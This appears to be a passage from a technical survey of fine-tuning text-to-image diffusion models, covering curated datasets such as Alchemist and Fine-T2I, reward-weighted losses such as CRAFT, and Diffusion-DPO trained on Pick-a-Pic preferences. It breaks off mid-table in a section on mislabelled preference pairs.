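The last two filtering stages for Emu's dataset required trained people. Startsev and colleagues replaced most of that labour with a score from a diffusion model. They started with roughly 10 billion web images, removed unsafe and small ones, then used fast classifiers to filter out images that were watermarked, blurry, ugly or damaged by compression. This left about a billion images. Removing near-duplicates and applying a stricter quality score reduced the set to 300 million. They ignored the original captions throughout, reasoning that a bad caption is easier to replace than a good image.

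The final score relies on the cross-attention weights between the image and the words of a prompt. It works as follows.

1. The team wrote one fixed prompt out of 23 words and phrases about image quality, from "detailed" and "cinematic" to "ugly" and "pixelated".
2. People scored 1,000 images by hand, which gave the team a better group and a worse group.
3. A pre-trained diffusion model processed each image once with the fixed prompt, at a noise level a quarter of the way from clean image to pure noise. With less noise the prompt has little influence, and with much more the noise drowns out the signal.
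4. For each layer of the network and each word, the program took the map of attention weights over the image and reduced it to one number, its norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights).
5. For each combination of layer and word, the program went through every pairing of a better image with a worse one and counted how often the better image had the higher norm.
6. It kept the combinations with the highest counts. An image's score is the sum of its norms for those combinations.

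Suppose 400 of the 1,000 images fall in the better group and 600 in the worse one, which gives 240,000 pairs of one better and one worse image. For a layer and word that carry no information about quality, the count would be about 120,000. A count of 200,000 means that the better image ranked higher in 83% of the pairs.

The words are just convenient probes, and their meanings play no direct part in the scoring. If better images happened to produce a stronger response to "ugly" in some layer, that response would raise an image's score. The method extends 1,000 human judgements to 300 million images.

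Startsev and colleagues then took the 3,350 highest-scoring images. Like Emu's specialists, they left out minimalist pictures, because those had barely improved the model in their trials. They also left out pictures with heavily blurred backgrounds, because those made training more stable but the tuned model worse.

To test whether the attention score helped, Startsev and colleagues built another set of the same size using stricter thresholds on ready-made classifiers for aesthetics, technical quality and complexity. Judges found images from models tuned on the two sets about equally attractive, but preferred those from the Alchemist-tuned models for relevance to the prompt in 78% to 94% of comparisons, and for freedom from defects in 62% to 79%. The researchers think this is probably because the ready-made classifiers favoured overcrowded images and the strict thresholds skewed the mix of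 subjects. A small set can therefore make a model follow prompts less well even when every image in the set scores highly.

### Gains and costs on five base models

The team fully fine-tuned five versions of Stable Diffusion on the 3,350 images. Three trained annotators then compared images from each tuned model with images from its base model on 500 test prompts, and a majority vote decided each comparison. In the table, 0.50 means the two models tied.

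| Base model | Aesthetic quality | Complexity | Relevance to prompt | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| SD 2.1 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| SDXL | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| SD 3.5 Medium | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| SD 3.5 Large | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.41 |

Complexity here means richness of detail, and fidelity means freedom from defects and distortions. The biggest gains were in complexity, which the scoring method explicitly selected for. Startsev and colleagues found no significant difference in relevance to the prompt for most of the models, and think relevance depends more on architecture, pre-training data and dedicated alignment methods.

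The control models were the same base models tuned on 3,350 images from LAION-Aesthetics, an open collection, all with aesthetic scores of at least 6.5. Against these controls, the Alchemist versions won 56% to 60% of comparisons on aesthetic quality and 72% to 78% on complexity. Relevance was again close to even. The choice among attractive images therefore matters too, though it affects richness of detail more than beauty.

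The clearest drawback is the fidelity of 0.41 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which fell to 0.40 when annotators judged non-square images. Startsev and colleagues offer two explanations: a more detailed scene has more places where something can go wrong, and newer models have probably already gone through fine-tuning that the extra stage disturbs. Their control supports the second. The LAION-tuned version made much less complex images than the Alchemist version, yet it also lost on fidelity, 0.45 to 0.55. If detail alone caused the defects, the plainer images should have had fewer. Further fine-tuning on either set seems to have harmed a model that its developers had probably already fine-tuned.

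Automatic scores were mixed. ImageReward and HPSv2 rose for all five models. CLIP similarity to the prompt rose for only two, and the changes were tiny. The team also measured a Fréchet distance, calculated like FID but with a newer network, between the models' images and a set of 30,000 high-quality Midjourney pictures. It improved for four models. For SDXL it worsened from 73.4 to 97.4, and to 108.9 with the LAION control. This distance grows when outputs become less varied or take on a style unlike the comparison set, so the increase alone doesn't show which happened to SDXL.

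*Alchemist* claims in its abstract to improve quality "while preserving diversity and style". Startsev and colleagues judged diversity by looking at example images and saw no noticeable decline. They didn't calculate how much images for the same prompt vary before and after tuning, which is where one would expect a narrow training set to reduce diversity. So whether fine-tuning on 3,350 images preserves diversity is still unknown for these models, as it is for Emu.

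### Does quality beat quantity?

Both teams conclude that a few excellent images are better than many good ones. Startsev and colleagues tested this by lowering the score an image needed for inclusion, which gave sets of about 7,000 and 19,000 images. The 3,350-image version beat the 19,000-image version on aesthetic quality for every base model, in 60% to 75% of comparisons, and the larger sets still did worse after a separate search for better training settings. The results against the 7,000-image version were less consistent. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large the two were nearly even, with the smaller set winning 52% of comparisons on aesthetic quality and 47% on complexity. For the two oldest models, judges leaned towards the larger sets on relevance to the prompt, where the small set won only 43% to 46% of comparisons.

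This experiment changed the size and the quality of the dataset together. Lowering the threshold keeps the original images and adds worse ones, so the top 3,350 make up about 48% of the middle set and 18% of the largest. Tuning on 3,350 images drawn at random from the 19,000 would separate the two effects. If that model did as badly as the one tuned on all 19,000, the weaker images would be the cause. Startsev and colleagues report no such run.

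Emu's size test did hold quality constant, since the subsets were random, and more images helped. Another comparison in *Alchemist* points the other way. The team also tuned models on all 31,000 LAION-Aesthetics images that were large enough. Alchemist's average win rate against these models was slightly higher than against the ones tuned on 3,350 LAION images, at 0.63 compared with 0.58 on aesthetic quality and 0.54 compared with 0.48 on relevance. Nine times as much data of roughly the same kind therefore brought no visible benefit, though this evidence is indirect because nobody compared the two LAION versions with each other.

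The two papers support only a narrow claim, that adding images clearly worse than those already in the set makes a tuned model's output less attractive. Neither shows that 3,000 excellent images would beat 30,000 equally excellent ones. Curated sets may stop at a few thousand images simply because nobody can find more of that quality.

*Fine-T2I* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach, with an open set of about 6.3 million pairs, nearly 1,900 times the size of Alchemist. All but 168,000 of the images are synthetic. A language model wrote 44.8 million prompts, and filters for duplicates, safety and consistency cut these to 5.2 million. Two strong open generators, Z-Image and FLUX.2, then made one to three images per prompt, and an aesthetic predictor picked the best. A vision-language model checked each image against its prompt and looked for typical defects. The filters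 on finished images discarded about 70% of the pairs. The real photographs came from sites where photographers share their work, and they had to meet a higher aesthetic threshold.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues improved two models with one pass over this set. They tuned SDXL with LoRA and fully tuned LlamaGen, which builds an image from a sequence of tokens and isn't a diffusion model. On 500 prompts from a public leaderboard, human judges preferred the tuned LlamaGen to the original 80.7% of the time for visual quality and 65.3% of the time for faithfulness to the prompt. SDXL also improved in the human evaluation. On GenEval, an automatic test of whether a picture contains the right objects, counts, colours and positions, SDXL's score rose from 0.55 to 0.61 and LlamaGen's from 0.32 to 0.41.

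Fine-T2I improved prompt-following, whereas Alchemist barely improved it in SDXL. The difference in size may be one reason, but the sets also differ in content. Many Fine-T2I prompts deliberately ask for particular counts, colours or positions, and a vision-language model filtered out pictures that got them wrong. A model trained on Z-Image's output also partly learns to imitate that newer and stronger generator, whereas Alchemist's images come from the web. The two teams also used different prompts and judges in their evaluations. Ma, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned LlamaGen on their set and on two other open ones, T2I-2M and BLIP3o-60k, and theirs gave clearly better results, but they included neither Alchemist nor a small sample of their own data. The obvious next experiment is to fine-tune the same base model on Alchemist, on 3,350 pairs from Fine-T2I and on 6 million pairs from Fine-T2I,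 but this comparison is still missing.

Lee, Millon and colleagues (2026), in *Krea 2 Technical Report*, describe an image generator from the company Krea that was pre-trained without synthetic images. They found that even a small proportion of such images biases a model's output, because they are easier to learn, and that this effectively caps the model's quality. Their warning concerns pre-training, so fine-tuning on synthetic images may still help a developer whose base model is well below the cap, as SDXL is by 2026 standards.

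### New captions

Fine-tuning a text-to-image model requires a caption for every picture, and the captions determine which words the model associates with the pictures' qualities. If a curated photograph of a dog on a beach in warm evening light is captioned "a dog on a beach", the model learns to produce warm light by default when a prompt asks for a dog on a beach. If the caption also mentions the evening light, the model can tie the light to those words, and a user who leaves them out will see less of it. If the caption is a scrap of web text like "SUMMER SALE", the model learns a weaker link between prompts and pictures.

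Dai and colleagues had people write captions for all 2,000 of Emu's images. They suspect that this is why faithfulness improved, since captions from the web are noisy, but they didn't test this by tuning on the same images with the original captions. Startsev and colleagues replaced the web captions with ones from a captioning model. In preliminary trials, moderately descriptive captions that resembled users' prompts gave better results than exhaustive ones. As in the example of the dog, this may be because an exhaustive caption spells out the light, the colours and the composition, so less of the picture's appeal carries over to short prompts that don't mention them.

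Yet Alchemist's new captions did not make its models reliably more faithful, so good captions on a few thousand images are not enough by themselves. Startsev and colleagues don't say whether the LAION images in their control also received new captions. The roughly even scores for relevance would suggest that captions mattered very little at this scale if those images kept their web text, but would not show whether captions mattered if they were recaptioned too.

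More recent work uses captions of several lengths. Fine-T2I contains both short prompts and longer rewritten ones, with images generated separately from each, and its photographs have captions of both kinds. For Krea 2, Lee, Millon and colleagues extract any visible text from an image, then give it to a captioning model together with available facts such as camera settings or the names of people shown. A cheaper language model rewrites the long caption in various lengths and formats. Long captions made training converge faster, so the team used mostly those, with enough short and medium ones to prepare the model for the way people write prompts. The team also trained a separate program to expand users' short prompts before they reach the image model.

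Accurate captions can make even bad pictures useful. If the caption of a blurred photograph mentions the blur, the model learns what blur is, and users can later ask for it or steer away from it. Lee, Millon and colleagues therefore used quality scores in pre-training only to drop extremely poor images, and kept many pictures that an aesthetic filter would have removed. They argue that such filters are biased, for example because they treat deliberate motion blur as a flaw.

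### Between pre-training and preferences

Emu's training ended with fine-tuning on the 2,000 images. Newer models are fine-tuned on the curated set in the middle of training, before preference training. According to Ma, Zhang and colleagues, leading developers alternate fine-tuning and preference training over several rounds, but the study they cite is about a model that reasons about images and doesn't generate them.

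Krea 2, which Krea released with open weights in June 2026, went through five main stages.

1. *Pre-training* at rising resolutions, on a broad mix of images with little filtering for beauty.
2. *Midtraining* on sources that the team chose for their quality and range of styles. The team checked that rare subjects had not dropped out by searching its captions for about five million concepts taken from Wikipedia.
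3. *Supervised fine-tuning* on a small, hand-curated set.
4. *Preference optimisation* on pairs of images, first a large number of automatically generated pairs and then pairs judged by Krea's own staff.
5. *Reinforcement learning* against several reward models at once.

Emu's recipe goes straight from web images to a few thousand images of the desired quality, so most subjects have no example at that quality. Midtraining first moves the model part of the way toward that quality, using images that cover far more subjects. According to Lee, Millon and colleagues, it is typically also the last stage at which they can add abilities such as rendering text or handling new domains. That agrees with Emu's hypothesis that a small curated set brings out what a model can already do.

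In the fine-tuning stage, the Krea team trained separate copies of the model on curated images from different visual domains, then merged their weights into one general model. This stage particularly helped reduce the oversaturated colours and unnatural textures of earlier versions. Merging helped less in later stages because the improvements in different copies began to conflict. The team also repeats the claim that quality matters far more than scale once the set is large enough, but it doesn't specify how large or provide a comparison to support the claim.

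It is practical to do supervised fine-tuning before preference training. Supervised fine-tuning can use pictures the model would never have produced, such as professional photographs. Preference training at Krea mostly uses pairs in which at least one image comes from the model, and a choice between two oversaturated pictures teaches the model little about good colour. Once fine-tuning has removed the common faults, people can choose between images based on finer differences. The staff who judged the final pairs knew the model's strengths and quirks, so their choices could target the faults that remained after training on the curated images.

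## Weighting curated images by their reward

Supervised fine-tuning gives every image in a curated set the same influence, even if the curators found one superb and another barely acceptable. The smallest change that uses this information multiplies each image's denoising loss by a weight $w$ taken from a reward model:

$$L_w = \mathbb{E}\left[w(c, x_0)\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2\right]$$

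An image with weight 0.9 has as much influence as three copies of an image with weight 0.3, so when all weights are positive, they act like the acceptance rates in the reweighting formula. A negative weight pushes the model away from an image, which no dataset can do under the ordinary loss.

### Good-or-bad ratings and keeping the best

In *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 to draw the right number of objects in the right colours and places. They generated about 27,500 images from simple prompts such as "two blue dogs in the forest", and labellers marked each image as a good or bad match for its prompt. The labellers accepted 70% of the images for colour prompts but only 34% for counting prompts. A small network on top of CLIP learned to predict these marks as a number between 0 and 1, which became the image's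 weight.

Because the generated images varied little, the model overfitted to them. Lee and colleagues therefore added the ordinary denoising loss on 625,000 attractive web images:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\left[r(c,x_0)\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\rVert^2\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{web}}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\rVert^2\right]$$

They measured FID against ordinary photographs, and the average reward on 120 test prompts.

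| Training data | FID (lower is better) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 13.97 | 0.43 |
| Labelled images | 26.59 | 0.69 |
| Labelled and 16,000 unlabelled generated images | 21.02 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus web images | 16.76 | 0.79 |

The web images undid much of the damage to FID without lowering the reward. That reward comes from the same network that supplied the weights, so human ratings are better evidence. In half of the comparisons, at least seven of nine raters found that the tuned model matched the prompt better. The base model was slightly ahead on image quality, winning 15% of comparisons to the tuned model's 10%. Lee and colleagues also saw oversaturated colours, duplicated objects and less variety for the same prompt.

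They compared the tuned model with the best of the base model's own output, a version of the test that is missing for Emu. The reward model picked four of every 16 base-model images. For matching the prompt, at least seven raters preferred the tuned model's images in 20% of comparisons and the selected images in 10%. On quality, the selected images won 20% to 3%. Tuning therefore improved prompt-following slightly more than selection did, but produced images of clearly lower quality.

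*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) uses simple binary weights. The current model generates $K$ images for each prompt, and the one with the highest reward gets weight 1 while the others get 0. RAFT then fine-tunes the model on the selected images and repeats the procedure with the new model. Only the ranking matters, so the method works the same whether a reward model's scores differ by hundredths or by tens.

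In their main image experiment, they improved Stable Diffusion 1.5's poor output at 256 by 256 pixels, using the ten CIFAR-10 class names as prompts and the aesthetic predictor as the reward. The average aesthetic score on these prompts rose from 4.63 to 6.14. Training took 8.4 minutes on one graphics card, compared with 415 minutes for DDPO, a reinforcement learning method that reached similar scores. This shows that the rule takes little compute, but a model that fails at an unusual resolution is easier to improve than one that already produces good images.

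*Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (2024) combined the two approaches a year later. It describes generating 100 images per prompt, keeping the top ten and weighting those by their reward.

### How CRAFT chooses its images

*CRAFT* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also filters generated images and weights the ones it keeps, but some of the weights can be negative. It uses a language model, Qwen-Plus, to rewrite each of 10,000 prompts from the HPDv2 dataset in more descriptive ways. The base model then generates images from both the original and the rewritten prompts.

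Sun and colleagues scored the images with HPSv2.1, PickScore and the LAION aesthetic predictor. They gave the first two, which take a prompt, the original one, so an image that followed an embellished prompt too far from the original request would tend to score lower. The main experiments used the strictest filter, which kept a prompt's group of images only if at least one image from a rewritten prompt beat the original prompt's image on all three scores. This left 2,312 samples. They put the three scores on comparable scales, combined them with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and kept the 100 highest-scoring images.

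During training, the program pairs each image with the original prompt, so the model learns to respond to a short prompt with the kind of picture the base model makes for a longer one. Some of CRAFT's improvement may come from this built-in prompt rewriting. Giving the base model the rewritten prompts at test time would measure how much of it does, but Sun and colleagues don't report that comparison.

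### From four rewards to four weights

The weight of an image depends on how it compares with the others in its group. CRAFT computes an advantage for each image, which is its distance from the group's mean reward in standard deviations:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_N) + \varepsilon}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Suppose four images for the prompt "a dog on a beach" have combined rewards of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 1.0. Their mean is 0.7 and their standard deviation is 0.187.

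| Image | Reward | Difference from mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.2 | −1.07 |
| B | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.53 |
| C | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1.0 | +0.3 | +1.60 |

The program multiplies each image's squared denoising error by its weight and averages the results. The model lowers this loss by predicting the noise in D more accurately and the noise in A and B less accurately. C has no effect on the loss, though it may be a good picture.

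Dividing by the standard deviation also hides how much the images differ in reward. Rewards of 0.705, 0.706, 0.707 and 0.710 would give almost exactly the same weights as rewards with the same relative spacing but much larger gaps, even though differences of a few thousandths could easily be errors of the reward model.

### The claimed lower bound

Sun and colleagues present a theorem that connects this loss to group-based reinforcement learning, which generates several images per prompt and rewards each one relative to the rest. Its objective for a group of $G$ images is

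$$\hat J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{p_\theta(x^{(i)} \mid c)}{p_{\text{old}}(x^{(i)} \mid c)}\,\hat A_i\right]$$

where $p_{\text{old}}$ is the model that generated the images. The theorem states that, for a small enough learning rate, $\hat J$ is at least a constant minus the advantage-weighted denoising loss. If so, lowering the loss would raise a guaranteed minimum for the objective.

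For positive advantages, two inequalities support such a bound. Any positive ratio $u$ satisfies $u \geq 1 + \log u$, and the log-probability of an image is at least a constant minus its denoising loss when the noise levels are suitably weighted. Multiplying by a positive advantage preserves both inequalities. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), a paper on language models, likewise treats ordinary supervised fine-tuning as maximising a loose lower bound on a reinforcement learning objective.

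A negative advantage turns the lower bound that training needs into an upper bound. Suppose an image's true log-probability is −100 and the denoising loss gives a lower bound of −103. Multiplying both by an advantage of +1 keeps the estimate below the true value. An advantage of −1 changes them to +103 and +100, so the estimate is too high. Training could then lower the original bound from −103 to −110 without making the image any less probable.

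The appendix doesn't deal with this case. Its proof gives the log-probability bound correctly as an inequality, then replaces it with an equality. The gap between the two sides changes as the model's weights change, so it can't be treated as a constant. The proof then replaces the exponential with a first-order approximation, whose error can have either sign, but still ends with "greater than or equal to". The advantages in a group average zero, so every group whose rewards differ contains negative advantages, and the theorem as stated doesn't follow.

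*Efficient iterative policy optimization* (2016) had already described this problem, noting that the bound requires positive rewards and that negative ones need an upper bound on the probability instead. Adding a constant to all rewards also works, because it doesn't change which model is best. Adding 1.07 to the weights in the example gives 0, 0.53, 1.07 and 2.67. But training would then pull the model towards the below-average image B, and according to the 2016 paper, such a shift can make learning very slow.

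*SPG* (Wang, Rashidinejad et al., 2025) solves the problem for diffusion models that generate text by maximising a lower bound on the probability of good answers and minimising an upper bound on that of bad ones. Accuracy on four reasoning tests was 2.6 to 27 percentage points higher than with earlier reinforcement learning methods, though SPG also changed how training masks the text. *Boundary-Guided Policy Optimization for Memory-efficient RL of Diffusion Large Language Models* (2025) also uses different inequalities for positive and negative advantages.

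*Advantage Weighted Matching* (Xue, Ge and colleagues, 2025) provides a better justification for the signed loss than the theorem does. It shows that, under idealised conditions, the loss's gradient at the current model matches DDPO's up to a positive factor at each noise level. A small step on this loss therefore also improves the reinforcement learning objective at that noise level, although the loss is not a bound. This holds only for images the current model has just generated for the given prompt, and Xue and colleagues use each batch for a single update. CRAFT, by contrast, generates its images once from rewritten prompts, keeps the best and trains on them for 120 or 200 steps. Its learning rate of 0.00005 is also at least five times the rates that Sun and colleagues cite to justify the small-step assumption.

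Negative weights can also make training unstable. Squared error has no upper limit, so the model can keep lowering the loss by making its predictions for bad images worse. *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (2025) reports that negative terms damaged the images after several hundred steps, and that capping these terms stopped the damage. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* points out that dropping negative examples avoids the problem but also keeps the model closer to its data, so it can improve less before it needs new samples.

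*V-GRPO* (2026) found that training went poorly when group-based reinforcement learning used the denoising loss directly. The suspected reason is that the loss varies so much between noise levels that drawing the level at random can obscure the effect of the reward.

CRAFT may avoid most of this trouble because its runs are short and its 100 images come from the top of the ranking. Top-ranked images usually score above their group's average, so most of their weights were probably positive. Sun and colleagues don't report how many were negative. If few were, the experiments mostly tested ordinary positive weighting and provide little evidence about whether the signed loss is safe.

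### Scores used in filtering and scores held out

A model trained on images chosen using HPSv2.1 and the aesthetic predictor should score higher on both. Sun and colleagues therefore also tested with ImageReward and MPS, which they had not used for filtering. MPS is a preference model that rates several aspects of an image. The table gives averages for SDXL on 3,200 HPDv2 prompts. Diffusion-DPO learns from existing preference pairs, and SPO creates new pairs during training.

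| Model | HPSv2.1 (used in filtering) | Aesthetic score (used in filtering) | ImageReward (held out) | MPS (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 27.93 | 5.803 | 0.819 | 14.35 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 29.76 | 5.851 | 1.037 | 14.70 |
| SPO | 32.32 | 6.015 | 1.103 | 15.36 |
| CRAFT | 32.67 | 6.031 | 1.312 | 15.62 |

CRAFT's lead over SPO is small on the two scores used in filtering and larger on ImageReward, so the model didn't just learn to raise the scores it was filtered on. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, CRAFT again led on both held-out scores, but SPO had the higher aesthetic score.

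A held-out scorer can still share a filter's biases. *Guidance Matters* (2026), which shares several authors with *CRAFT*, shows that both HPSv2 and ImageReward give higher scores to strongly guided images. Raising SDXL's guidance scale from 5.5 to 20 increased both scores, even though it oversaturated colours and added artefacts. A tuned model could therefore gain on ImageReward by imitating the effects of strong guidance. PickScore and the aesthetic predictor didn't show this bias, and they make up 60% of CRAFT's combined reward, which should limit the effect. *Guidance Matters* didn't test MPS.

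Human judges in a user study also favoured CRAFT, but Sun and colleagues do not report in the text how many judges or prompts they used. On GenEval, SDXL's overall score rose from 55.1 to 58.0. Its score for drawing two requested objects rose from 71.0 to 86.4, but its score for counting, one of the skills Lee and colleagues had tried to teach, fell from 42.8 to 36.9.

Sun and colleagues separated the effect of the weights from the effect of the selection by training SDXL on the same 100 images with the ordinary loss. The base scores below are for the Pick-a-Pic prompts, where CRAFT's scores are identical to its scores in this comparison.

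| Model | HPSv2.1 | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 27.95 | 5.844 | 0.649 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the 100 images | 30.91 | 6.040 | 1.110 |
| CRAFT | 32.18 | 6.080 | 1.308 |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounted for about 70% of the improvement in HPSv2.1 and ImageReward and 83% of the improvement in the aesthetic score, and weighting the images by reward added the rest.

Choosing the top 100 images seems to matter less than the paper suggests. In another test, fine-tuning on them gave an HPSv2.1 score of 33.23, compared with 33.10 for 500 random images that passed the filter. Even the 500 lowest-scoring images that passed gave 31.86, far above untuned SDXL. Using all 2,312 gave only 32.20. Their average quality should be about the same as that of the random 500, so image quality can't explain the gap. One possible cause is the longer training, 1,000 steps instead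 of 500.

### What 100 samples cost

The paper's formula, $n(N+1)$ with $n = 10{,}000$ prompts and $N = 4$, gives about 50,000 images generated by the base model, from which CRAFT selected the final 100. The number generated may be higher, because the paper defines $N$ once as the number of rewrites per prompt and once as the number of images per rewritten prompt. CRAFT needs no new preference data, but it depends on reward models trained on hundreds of thousands of human judgements.

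Training then reuses the few images many times. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, 120 steps with a batch size of 128 make 15,360 training examples, so each image appears about 154 times. For SDXL, which trains for 200 steps, each image appears 256 times.

The claimed speed-up of 11 to 220 times covers only the fine-tuning stage. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuning with CRAFT took 1.9 hours of computing on an H100 graphics card, compared with 22 for SPO and 415.6 for Diffusion-KTO, another preference method. Generating and filtering the images took 6.9 more hours. For SDXL, fine-tuning took 4.0 hours and preparing the images took 20.1.

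Even with preparation time included, CRAFT is 47 times faster than Diffusion-KTO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 26 times faster than Diffusion-DPO on SDXL. Its speed advantage over SPO, the strongest competing method on most scores for SDXL, falls to about 2.5 times on either model. The appendix reports CRAFT's total time but does not compare it with SPO's.

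## Learning from pairs of better and worse images

CRAFT takes its weights from reward models, which developers train on people's choices between images. Diffusion-DPO trains the diffusion model directly on those choices. Wallace and colleagues introduced it in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), adapting direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for language models. Each training example has a prompt and two images, one of which a person preferred. The developer needs no reward model and generates no images during training.

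### From a reward to four denoising errors

The derivation starts from the ideal solution of the KL-regularised objective, $p^*(x \mid c) = p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)\,e^{r(c,x)/\beta}/Z(c)$. As Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, set out, solving it for the reward gives

$$r(c,x) = \beta \log\frac{p^*(x \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c)$$

An image has a high reward if the ideal model produces it much more often than the reference model does. DPO puts the model in training, $p_\theta$, in place of $p^*$. Nobody can compute $Z(c)$, which is a sum over all possible images, but the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(c)$ cancels. With $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, the loss for one pair is

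$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w \mid c)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l \mid c)}\right)$$

A language model can calculate these probabilities exactly, but a diffusion model can't, because the probability of a finished image is a sum over the vast number of noisy sequences that lead to it. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) retraces how Diffusion-DPO avoids this calculation.

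1. It replaces the probability of the finished image with the probability of the whole path from noise to image. The KL divergence between two models' paths is at least as large as the divergence between their finished images, so the penalty for leaving the reference model becomes stricter.
2. The log-ratio of a path is a sum over denoising steps. Because $-\log\sigma$ is a convex function, the average loss over single steps is never below the loss for the whole path. Training on one random step at a time therefore lowers an upper bound.
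3. The exact calculation needs paths that run backwards through the model. Diffusion-DPO simply adds noise to the finished image instead, which is cheap but only approximates those paths.
4. Each step now compares Gaussian distributions, and their log-ratio reduces to a difference between squared errors.

Let $e_\theta(x)$ be the squared denoising error of the model in training on a noisy version of image $x$, and $e_{\text{ref}}(x)$ the reference model's error on the same noisy version. The final loss is

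$$-\log\sigma\Big(\kappa\big\{[e_{\text{ref}}(x^w) - e_\theta(x^w)] - [e_{\text{ref}}(x^l) - e_\theta(x^l)]\big\}\Big)$$

The scale $\kappa$ combines $\beta$, the number of steps and a step weighting, which developers usually keep constant. For each pair, the program runs both networks on both images and gets four errors.

At the start of training the two networks are identical, so the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. If the scale is 5,000 and the error on the preferred image falls by 0.0001 while the error on the rejected one rises by 0.0001, the expression in braces is 0.0002. Multiplying it by the scale gives 1, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(1) = 0.313$. Quite different changes in the two errors give the same loss if they also make the expression 0.0002.

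| Error on preferred image | Error on rejected image | Scaled gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.0001 | +0.0001 | 1 | 0.313 |
| +0.0001 | +0.0003 | 1 | 0.313 |
| −0.0003 | −0.0001 | 1 | 0.313 |

The model has become worse at both images in the second row and better at both in the third. The loss is the same in both cases because it depends only on the gap.

### When both errors rise

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, found that training does move towards the second row. When they tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO for 2,000 steps, both errors tended to rise while the gap widened. With longer training, the images became oversaturated and developed texture artefacts.

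The shape of the loss makes this likely. Pre-training has already brought the error on the preferred image close to its minimum, so it can fall only a little further, while the error on the rejected image can rise without limit. Two images for the same prompt also have much in common, so a change to the weights that raises the error on one can easily raise it on the other.

Fu and colleagues limit how strongly the rejected image can influence each update. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two errors, and let $\lambda$ multiply the second. For a small step, the preferred image's error doesn't rise as long as

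$$\lambda \le \frac{\lVert g_w\rVert^2}{g_w \cdot g_l}$$

If the gradients point the same way and $g_l$ is twice as long, $\lambda$ may be at most 0.5. If their dot product is zero or negative, raising the rejected image's error doesn't harm the preferred one, so $\lambda$ needs no limit. Computing the gradients for all weights lengthened a training step from 183 to 314 seconds. The researchers instead used gradients at the network's output, which kept the step at 184 seconds but made the guarantee approximate, and they tightened the limit by a fixed safety margin.

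On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the safeguard raised the ImageReward score from 0.17 to 0.62. Two other ways of protecting the preferred image scored lower. DPOP, a method from language models that filters updates with a threshold, reached 0.37. MaPO, which gives the preferred image a fixed weight and drops the reference model, reached 0.33. But ordinary supervised fine-tuning scored 0.66 in the same test. The safety margin for this model cut the rejected image's permitted weight to a tenth of the limit, so the safeguarded method was probably close to supervised fine-tuning. On SDXL, the safeguard raised the score only from 1.02 to 1.03, and supervised fine-tuning lowered the untuned model's score from 0.90 to 0.85.

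### The people and pictures behind Pick-a-Pic

Nearly all of these experiments use Pick-a-Pic v2. Its training set has 959,040 pairs, according to *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025). Without the ties, about 12% of the pairs, 851,293 pairs remain for 58,960 prompts, or about 14 per prompt.

The *Pick-a-Pic* team collected the dataset through a web app and invited users through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. When the paper was published, 6,394 users had made 968,965 judgements. Users had to sign in with a Gmail or Discord account. The team banned those who judged implausibly fast, ran several copies of the app at once or generated sexual content. It also capped each user at 1,000 interactions, though it raised the cap from time to time.

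The pictures came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and variants of SDXL, at various guidance strengths, as *FestDPO* (2026) also notes. Users usually preferred a guidance scale of 9 to one of 3, so some pairs partly teach a model to imitate strong guidance. The choice of generators probably also explains the contrast between the two base models. The preferred pictures are mostly better than Stable Diffusion 1.5 can make, so imitating them helps that model but helps SDXL little. Li and colleagues found the same contrast in ImageReward scores. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, supervised fine-tuning reached 0.56 and Diffusion-DPO only 0.13, while on SDXL supervised fine-tuning reached 0.70 and Diffusion-DPO 0.96.

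Other people often can't predict the users' choices. Friends and colleagues of the app's makers scored 68.0% when they tried, with half a point given when only one side called a tie. Random guessing would have scored 56.8%. Some of the mismatch comes from careless clicks, and the judges also didn't know what picture the user had in mind.

### Wrong labels and machine labels

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Preferences Diverge*, showed 25 people one pair from the dataset, and 18 of them preferred the image that the user had rejected. They picked this pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such labels are. To measure the harm from such labels, they swapped some of the dataset's labels at random before training Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO.

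| Labels swapped | ImageReward |
|---|---|
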